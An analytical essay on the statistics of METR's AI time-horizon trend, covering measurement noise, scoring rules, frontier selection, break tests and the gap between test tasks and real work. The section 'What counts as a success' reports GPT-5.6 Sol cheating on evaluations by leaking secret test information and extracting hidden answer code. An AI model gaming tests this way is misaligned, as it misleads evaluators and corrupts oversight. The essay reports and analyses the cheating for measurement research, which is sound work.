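METR tried to estimate how much noise in its task lengths affects the horizons by adding more noise, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. But METR found no substantial effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The error therefore varies with release date and changes the slope. The horizon rose from 214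 minutes for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 about six months later, doubling about every 104 days. With the adjusted figure for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 166 days.

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In its February progress report, METR had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated and wrote that even longer tasks were needed (METR, 2026). Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, since it pays programmers at least $50 an hour.

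METR released a new version of the chart in November 2026. The accompanying update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks raise the ceiling on what the chart can measure, but a systematic error in their estimated lengths could still distort the recent slope.

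### What counts as a success

The horizon also depends on what evaluators count as a success. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

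METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the horizon with these attempts excluded and with them counted as successes. The last column of the table shows growth from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes over the 323 days between that model's release on 7 August 2025 and METR's post of 26 June 2026.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
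|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 194 days |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 75 days |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given | under 52 days |

In the first row, 11.3 hours is 678 minutes, or 3.17 times GPT-5's horizon. That is 1.66 doublings in 323 days, or one doubling every 194 days. Depending on the scoring rule, the horizon grew at about its long-run rate or almost four times as fast. The statistical uncertainty is also large. Even if we treat GPT-5's horizon as exact, the interval in the first row corresponds to doubling times from 93 to 663 days.

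GPT-5's figure also predates the March correction. If the correction lowered it by the full 20%, to 171 minutes, the three doubling times would become 163, 70 and under 50 days.

None of the three rules measures how often the model would have succeeded if it had worked honestly. In a made-up example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating gives 50% (three of six), which is right only if the model would have done as well on the attempts where it cheated as on the others. That is doubtful, since a model may cheat precisely when it can't find a solution. The honest rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

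That range is 1.7 units wide in log-odds. Dividing it by a steepness of 0.6 gives 2.8 doublings, so the scoring rule could change the horizon by a factor of seven. For GPT-5.6 Sol the factor was at least 24, partly because of the ceiling. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting it as success removed failures that had set an upper limit on the horizon.

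A constant rate of cheating would move all the horizons by similar amounts and barely affect the slope. If newer models cheat more, the error caused by the scoring rule grows over time and changes the slope. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers to detect cheating, but any cheating they miss still counts as success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

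METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but an analyst who prefers the 11.3-hour figure in the first row of the table because it fits the earlier trend cannot then cite it as evidence that the trend still holds.

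### Which models are on the chart

Forecasters mostly plot only the frontier. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because the model that comes out on top has usually been lucky as well as good. If n equally able models have independent, normally distributed errors, then

expected best score = true ability + c(n) · sd(e)

where c(n) is 0 for one model, about 1.0 for 4, 1.5 for 10 and 1.9 for 20. If n stays the same, every point on the frontier is too high by the same amount, and the slope is unaffected. If the number of releases grows, the frontier rises even when the models don't improve.

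In a hypothetical case, companies release 4 models in one year and 20 two years later, all equally able. If the standard deviation of the measurement error, sd(e), is 0.35 log points, the expected highest measured horizon rises by 0.84 × 0.35 = 0.29 log points, or 34%. This adds 0.15 log points a year to the measured slope.

More noise increases the overestimate, as more releases do. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies an sd(e) of about 0.64 instead of 0.35, which raises the expected overestimate for the best of four models from 0.36 log points to 0.66. Going from 4 releases to 20 would raise it by about as much. These figures are upper limits because METR's errors are partly shared, and a shared error doesn't favour one model over another.

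The formula also applies when models really do differ in ability, with the spread of true abilities in place of sd(e). More releases then produce a better best model, so the rise in the frontier is real and matters to anyone who wants to know what AI can do. But it still misleads an analyst who wants to know how much computing power or better methods improve a typical model, because some of the rise comes from more attempts.

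The rule for including models can change too. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it estimated new horizons for only 14 of 33 models. It left out models because they were no longer available, needed different software or had been far from the frontier when they came out. On its time horizons page, METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. METR attributes these gaps to limited capacity, but it also publishes only estimates it can stand behind. Near the ceiling, this could exclude the strongest models and make the slope too low.

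Most charts also omit models that companies keep to themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that when METR added such models to its study of Anthropic, the estimated speed-up in progress rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

### A wrong slope that researchers traced to its causes

Later work explained in detail why one well-known slope in AI research was wrong. Developers with a fixed amount of compute C can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Researchers describe the best model size N as N ∝ C^a, where the exponent a is the slope of the line when log N is plotted against log C.

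*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power of 0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found an exponent of about 0.50. With 100 times as much compute, a developer using the first exponent would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much data, while one using the second would increase both by a factor of 10. Hoffmann's team tested its result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with about the same compute.

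Hoffmann's team suspected that the discrepancy came from how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which was plausible but turned out not to be the main cause. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, and Kaplan's team had not matched this schedule to the length of each run.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, began by reproducing Kaplan's steep slope on two datasets. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time, in more than 900 training runs, and found three causes:

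- Kaplan's team had not counted the compute used by a model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models and a tiny share in large ones.
- The team had used the same warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, for every run. It lasted about 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text), longer than some small runs should have lasted in total. Large models trained briefly therefore did badly at low budgets, and the best size there looked too small.
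- The team had used the same training settings for all sizes, although small models need different ones.

With all three corrected, the exponent agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run was not necessary.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a model with 4 layers of width 128 has 0.8 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embeddings. A model with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1,470 million in its layers and 80 million in its embeddings. From the first model to the second, the total grows 215-fold, but the count without embeddings grows almost 1,900-fold.

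Suppose the true exponent is 0.50, so data also grows 215-fold. Compute is proportional to model size times data, so someone who ignores the embeddings sees size grow 1,900-fold and compute about 400,000-fold. The exponent appears to be ln 1,900 / ln 400,000, or 0.58. Ignoring embeddings also changes which size looks best for a given budget, especially among small models. Pearce and Song included both effects, simulated Hoffmann's study at the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and obtained an exponent close to 0.73.

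The two papers agree on the corrected slope but not on how much each cause contributed. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the published parameter counts behind Hoffmann's result were ambiguous by as much as 15%. The main conclusions held even when they deliberately introduced fairly large errors into the counts. Errors that added a fixed amount, or that changed systematically with model size, affected the conclusions most. Adding a fixed amount changes the counts of small models proportionally more, so it changes the slope on a logarithmic plot.

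Researchers could trace these causes because they could repeat the experiment. They trained new models, changed only the warm-up, and measured how much the slope changed. METR can measure the effect of its own choices by scoring stored attempts under three different rules, or by fitting its curves without a penalty. But it can't retrain the models of 2023 to 2026 with half the growth in compute, or with the same compute and older methods.

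## Has the slope changed, and how could one tell?

One way to look for a change of regime is to fit the trend to different periods and compare the slopes. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These doubling times correspond to growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year.

All three periods include the models since 2024, so comparing these figures understates any change that happened in 2024. The 95% interval for the 131-day estimate, 107 to 161 days, excludes 196, but the comparison isn't a statistical test. METR obtained the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't show how much the slope could vary because individual models happen to lie above or below the trend. METR gave no interval for the 89-day estimate.

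### How much of the speed-up could be measurement?

Uncertain human timings don't seem to be the cause. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The slope could change if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

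The shape of the success curve matters more, but it still changes the measured slope only slightly. A METR statistician tried about ten alternatives to the logistic curve and found that reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, or 0.43 log points (METR, March 2026). If that whole error had built up evenly over two years, removing it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to only about 96 days.

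The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also have made growth look faster in 2023 and 2024, while models were passing through it. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August, which is a doubling every 89 days. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time between the same two models is 126 days, still well below 196 days.

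The most recent models are harder to interpret. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year. Readers replied that the 80% horizon had grown quickly up to OpenAI's o3 and then returned to its earlier slope, while the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. The two horizons can diverge this way only if the success curves became flatter, and noisy task lengths near the ceiling would flatten them. Some of the latest growth in the 50% horizon may therefore be an artifact, though not the growth of 2024 and early 2025.

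### What one line through two regimes measures

Suppose the horizon doubled every 212 days for five years and then every 89 days for two. It would have doubled 8.6 times in the first period and 8.2 times in the second, or 16.8 times in seven years. The doubling time measured from start to end would be 2,557 days / 16.8 = 152 days, although the horizon never grew at that rate.

A fitted line gives yet another number, because least squares gives the most weight to growth in the middle of the period. For evenly spaced models, the growth rate at a point that is a fraction u of the way through the period has the weight

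w(u) = 6u(1 − u)

The last two years make up 29% of the period but get only 20% of the weight in the fit, which gives a doubling time of 166 days. If releases become more frequent, the later years get more weight and the fitted line becomes steeper.

The horizon will grow 17-fold over the next year if the second regime lasts and 3.3-fold if the first one returns. The pooled slope, with its doubling time of 152 days, implies 5.3-fold growth, which is wrong in both cases.

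### Testing for a break

The standard test for a change of regime at a known date comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. An analyst fits one line to all n models and then fits separate lines before and after the proposed date. The residual sum of squares (RSS) adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

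F = [ (RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / 2 ] / [ RSS of two lines / (n − 4) ]

The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, an intercept and a slope. The 4 is the number of coefficients in the two-line version.

In a made-up example with 12 models, fitting one line leaves a residual sum of squares of 2.7, and fitting two lines leaves a total of 1.2. F is then 0.75 / 0.15 = 5.0. If there were no break, F would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time, so the analyst would conclude that the trend had changed.

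That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and reports the largest F is more likely to get a high value by chance. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would yield at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Econometricians therefore compare the largest F with a higher threshold. In large samples without a trend, the threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9 when two coefficients may change and the search leaves out dates near either end, so the F of 5.0 would no longer be convincing. With a dozen models and a strong trend, an analyst should find the threshold by simulating series that have no break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Their method picks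 the dates that minimise the total RSS and tests whether each further break improves the fit by more than chance would.

All these tests need enough models on each side of the break. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's data show the trend over several years but are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. It points out that the confidence intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

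### A jump or a steeper slope?

Even a clear break in the trend is ambiguous, because a new technique might raise the horizon once and leave its growth rate unchanged, or it might make the horizon grow faster from then on.

The numbers in the next table are made up. A new model appears every six months, and the horizon is given in doublings from one minute, so 3 means 8 minutes. The first four models follow a line with one doubling every six months. The next three lie above that line.

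| Model | Observed | Jump of one doubling, old slope | No jump, steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 5.46 |
| 6 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.93 |
| 7 | 8.25 | 8.00 | 8.39 |
| 11 (two years later) | – | 12.00 | 14.25 |

Both versions fit every observation to within 0.3 doublings, while METR's usual error bars extend a full doubling in each direction. A Chow test would reject a single line but couldn't distinguish between the versions, because it lets the intercept and the slope change together. Two years later, one version predicts a horizon of 68 hours and the other predicts 325. Their forecasts don't differ by a full doubling until a year after model 7.

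The same ambiguity arises with Anthropic's models. The public models alone could show a single step at Claude Mythos, while the unreleased ones suggest a steeper slope, as thezvi notes.

A temporary speed-up also eventually looks like a jump. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.) Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would leave horizons about 10 times longer than on the old trend. If the old slope then returned, a later chart would show two parallel lines, one about 3.4 doublings above the other.

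### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

One way to guard against a spurious break is to judge each curve by how well it predicts later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

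Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. They included a single straight line, a line with one possible bend, a quadratic, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all others. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch first fitted each curve to only the earliest models, as few as four or five, and used it to predict the later ones. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and scoring them mainly on their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolated values for the days between record-setting releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

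Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single line. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so there was a jump as well as a steeper slope. On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

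WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, too short a period to detect a break reliably.

Testing on later data is a better safeguard than a break test whose date was chosen by searching the data, because a break that exists only by chance should predict badly. Some hindsight remains, since Epoch already knew by 2026, when it chose to give reasoning models their own line, that they had done well. The three measures that accelerated are also not independent confirmations, because they rate many of the same models, mostly on programming and mathematics. In those subjects, software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

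### When did the faster growth begin?

If reasoning models caused the change, the trend should not have bent before September 2024. One informal reanalysis of METR's frontier models fitted two joined line segments and repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median bend date was late April 2024, and 90% of the dates fell between January 2023 and May 2024. If the trend bent in late April, several models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would belong to the faster trend.

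The early date is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two segments have to meet. If the horizon in fact jumped by J log points at date T and its slope rose from s₁ to s₂, the extended lines cross earlier:

apparent bend = T − J / (s₂ − s₁)

Doubling times of 212 and 89 days correspond to slopes of 1.19 and 2.85 log points a year. A jump of 0.64 log points, slightly less than a doubling of the horizon, would move the apparent bend from September back to April. Epoch found a jump of this general kind, so the two results may be compatible.

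Estimates for individual models do not settle whether the faster trend began before reasoning models. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon rose from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 29 minutes for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, which implies a doubling time of 98 days. Neither is a reasoning model. But the March 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and if the growth is measured from that model, the doubling time is 242 days, which is no faster than the old trend. Whether the faster trend appears to start early therefore depends on how much weight the fit gives to the slow growth between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

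The cause may also be broader than reasoning models. Epoch notes that over the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power while answering. These changes did not begin on one date, and some could have helped models that show no long chains of reasoning.

### Different curves through the same points

A bent line is only one alternative to a steady exponential. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated the AI models' ability, the tasks' difficulty and the trend over time together in one Bayesian calculation, instead of fitting a line to horizon estimates that had already been computed. The trend in ability could take four shapes: linear, which means the horizon grows exponentially; quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

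The four shapes fitted METR's results almost equally well. Moss compared them with a score for predicting results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The linear version gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The dates at which the horizon reaches two much longer task lengths were very different:

| Shape | One-month horizon (average, 95% interval) | 125-year horizon (average, 95% interval) |
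|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The quadratic version reaches a one-month horizon about two years after the latest models in the data. The linear version reaches it ten months later, and on the earlier date its horizon is about a fifth of a month. By December 2029, the horizon is 125 years in the quadratic version and about ten months in the linear one.

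A little algebra explains why curves that agree so closely about the past can diverge so quickly. Suppose the true trend contains a small quadratic term c·t², and an analyst fits a straight line over a period of T years. At time v·T, the gap between curve and line is

gap = c·T²·(v² − v + 1/6)

Within the data, the gap is largest at either end of the period (v = 0 or 1), where it is c·T²/6. Two years after the end of a three-year period, v is 5/3 and the gap is 7.7 times as large. If the largest gap within the data is 0.3 log points (35%), the gap two years after the data end is 2.3 log points, a factor of 10.

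A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit those early years badly. When Moss added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points, but the older data had a visible kink that no smooth curve fit well. Moss did not try fitting a line with a break to the full data. Moss also says the published intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats human task times as exactly known.

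Moss's result doesn't contradict Epoch's. Most of the results that Moss held out for testing came from within the period of the data, where all the curves give similar values. Epoch tested its curves on later models, which is a harder test of shape, and even then it could rule out a single line more easily than it could choose among the accelerating curves.

### The case for a plateau

The most direct challenge to exponential growth came in February 2026 from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

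horizon = γ · σ( δ₁ · release date + δ₂ )

Here γ is the ceiling. The curve grows almost exponentially at first and is steepest at its inflection point, where it reaches half the ceiling. The fit placed that point on 6 June 2025, already in the past.

METR rejected sigmoid curves because it saw no sign of growth slowing. It adds that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimated ceilings.

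The inflection date depends on fitting the curve to minutes rather than to their logarithms. Predicting twice GPT-4's true horizon of 5.4 minutes adds 29 to the squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by only 10% adds 299. The last few models therefore determine the curve, and the earlier years of exponential growth hardly affect it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their error figures do not allow a fair comparison with METR's curve, which METR fitted to logarithms.

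Later models exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling. METR's horizons around June 2025 were a little over 100 minutes, which put the ceiling at about three and a half hours. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval that starts at 5.3 hours. Part of the difference comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.4 hours, just above the interval's lower bound. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR's update of November 2026 still found some capabilities on an exponential path.

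Ge and colleagues also proposed a version that these results undermine less. It treats the horizon as the product of base ability, which comes from a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and a boost from reasoning, with a separate sigmoid for each. The overall slope is then the sum of the slopes of the parts that are still growing. A trend can therefore continue even if each technique levels off, as long as new ones arrive in time. The fit placed the inflection for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026.

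This version and METR's long-run exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 models could not show which was more accurate. Both forecasts were too low. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a doubling time of about 200 days gives a time horizon of roughly 4 hours by February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI later published figures on its models' initial training that partly support the idea of a plateau in base ability. The figures measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that this measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved strongly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A plateau at one company therefore lasted until late 2025 and then ended, and a single sigmoid for base ability cannot reproduce that pattern.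 However, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

### The case for ever shorter doublings

The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI system able to do any intellectual work a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if AI will ever reach that level, the doubling time must at some point shorten. METR's note on the limits of time horizons calls this a good argument, but the argument doesn't show when the doubling time would shorten or how quickly.

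A simple version makes each doubling take q times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes D days, then

time for n doublings = D · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

When q is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only D / (1 − q) days. The table uses D = 131 and illustrative values of q.

| q | Growth in two years | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 33-fold | never |
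| 1.00 | 48-fold | never |
| 0.95 | 83-fold | 7.2 years |
| 0.90 | 213-fold | 3.6 years |

The uncertain parameter in the AI Futures timelines model plays the same role as q. It affects the forecast so much because small differences in its value compound with every doubling.

The past trend doesn't determine q, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, because the speed-up could have been gradual or sudden. Suppose the doubling time fell from 212 days to 89 over roughly 12 doublings. If it fell gradually, q was (89/212)^(1/12), or 0.93. Starting from a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would become infinite in about five years if q stayed at 0.93. If the doubling time instead changed once, in 2024, q was 1 both before and after the change, and at that value the horizon never becomes infinite.

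Moss's analysis slightly favoured acceleration, since the power law could have curved either way and it curved upwards. But when Moss tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, the estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumptions, so the data contained no information about it.

Models released after METR's January estimate provide a weak test of whether the slope has changed. A chart on Dror Poleg's website uses METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026 and gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as the 131 days in January. If doubling times were steadily getting shorter, that figure should have fallen further. But METR's March correction lowered the newest horizons most, which would hide some acceleration, and those horizons were already near the ceiling.

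## Does a trend on test tasks hold for real work?

The slopes discussed so far come mostly from test tasks, which are self-contained and easy to score. Forecasters usually want to know about ordinary work. Suppose that the time horizon on real work is a fraction k of the horizon on tests:

real horizon = k × test horizon

In log points, the growth rates add:

slope on real work = slope on tests + growth rate of k

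If k is constant, its growth rate is zero, so the two slopes are equal and real work stays log₂(1/k) doublings behind the tests. If k falls over time, its growth rate is negative, so performance improves more slowly on real work than on the tests.

In the made-up example below, the test horizon is 16 hours and doubles every 131 days, and k starts at 1/32.

| | Tests | Real work, k stays at 1/32 | Real work, k falls to 1/128 |
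|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon today | 16 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Horizon in two years | 760 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Doubling time | 131 days | 131 days | about 200 days |

If k is constant, real work always lags test tasks by five doublings, or 22 months. Today's horizons are the same whether or not k is constant, so a single measurement of the gap, however large, provides no evidence about the slope.

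### Similar slopes at different levels

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were roughly 50 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put these benchmarks about two years behind the others. This lag is consistent with a constant k, because a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

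Tesla's self-driving software was the exception, with a horizon that doubled only about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. If the horizon on software tasks doubles three times a year, k falls by a factor of five each year. Self-driving was also the only domain where METR's data did not come from a benchmark. This shows that slopes can differ between domains, though one series about driving is not enough to determine what happens in office work.

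The agreement among the other slopes is weaker evidence than it looks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score. METR could not estimate both a horizon and the steepness b from that score, so it assumed b = 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true b is much higher, and the assumption made the slope too steep. Researchers may also build benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect rapid progress. Developers can then train on similar tasks, since benchmark tasks are easy to run and score. METR said it did not know whether horizons on real tasks differ from those on benchmarks by a constant factor or grow at a different rate.

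AI may be improving at different rates on test tasks and real work. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check as in programming and mathematics.

### Witkin's objections to METR's tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. Some of his objections concern only the trend's level, but others could affect its slope.

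Witkin's first objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. They rarely penalize a single mistake, never involve working with other agents, and seldom take place in an environment that changes unless the AI acts on it. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model in its 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. His objection is a strong argument that METR's horizons are too long for real work. But Kwa and colleagues found that success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, so it is a weaker argument against the slope.

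Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the answers in training. He checked 35 of the 46 task families in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. This exposure would make the measured slope too steep if newer models benefited more than older ones, whereas an equal benefit would affect only the level. METR later found that removing public tasks lowered the measured performance of Claude Opus 4.6 far more than that of most other models. That is compatible with newer models having benefited more, although METR considers the model's scores genuine.

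His other complaints are about the people who timed the tasks. There were about three successful timings per HCAST task, and METR recruited the workers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, though it also offered bonuses for success and speed. A simple model of the resulting bias is

recorded time = A × (true time)^(1 + ε)

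measured slope = (1 + ε) × true slope

If the workers all take 50% longer than typical engineers, A is 1.5 and the slope doesn't change. The slope changes only if the bias depends on task length. If hourly pay doubled the recorded time of a 16-hour task but had no effect on a one-minute task, ε would be 0.10, and a true doubling time of 131 days would appear as 119. Witkin is right that three people from one network can't represent all software engineers, but even a large error in the longest timings would change the slope only modestly.

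### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on real work. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (by the writer Ramez Naam, November 2026) used these data to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do and that the gap is growing. Naam put the 80% horizon on internal work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

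Naam compared these figures with horizons inferred from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The inferred horizons were roughly 9 hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly 6 hours, which is 41 times Google's. The AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project, was more than 100 times too high by the same standard.

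Part of the gap comes from the definition of task length. METR times people who are new to a project and therefore slower than the project's regular staff. Naam acknowledges this and cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If it were tenfold, other causes would have to explain a factor of only about three. He also grants that AI 2027 used METR's definition and warned of a possible gap.

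Google published data for a single period, so only OpenAI's data can show a trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

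In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) gave success rates for agents working on their own. Naam notes that the method had changed, so the two series shouldn't be joined. The first two rows of the table show OpenAI's figures. The other rows come from fitting METR's success curve to those figures, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
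|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Steepness b | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely moved, which supports Naam's conclusion that real work is falling further behind. But the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 4.3 months. The two horizons grew at different rates because the success curve became flatter. Naam's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his choice of the 80% horizon.

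That choice also makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks in the table. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time 6 months instead of 19. Results on shorter tasks would give a better estimate because they would require less extrapolation.

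Naam bases his claim that the gap is widening on at most five monthly readings, from June to October. METR's trend predicts 0.9 doublings over those four months, so even if the real horizon had not grown, the gap would have widened less than twofold. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The data can therefore support the claim that real-work horizons are much shorter, but there are too few readings to establish a lasting difference in slope.

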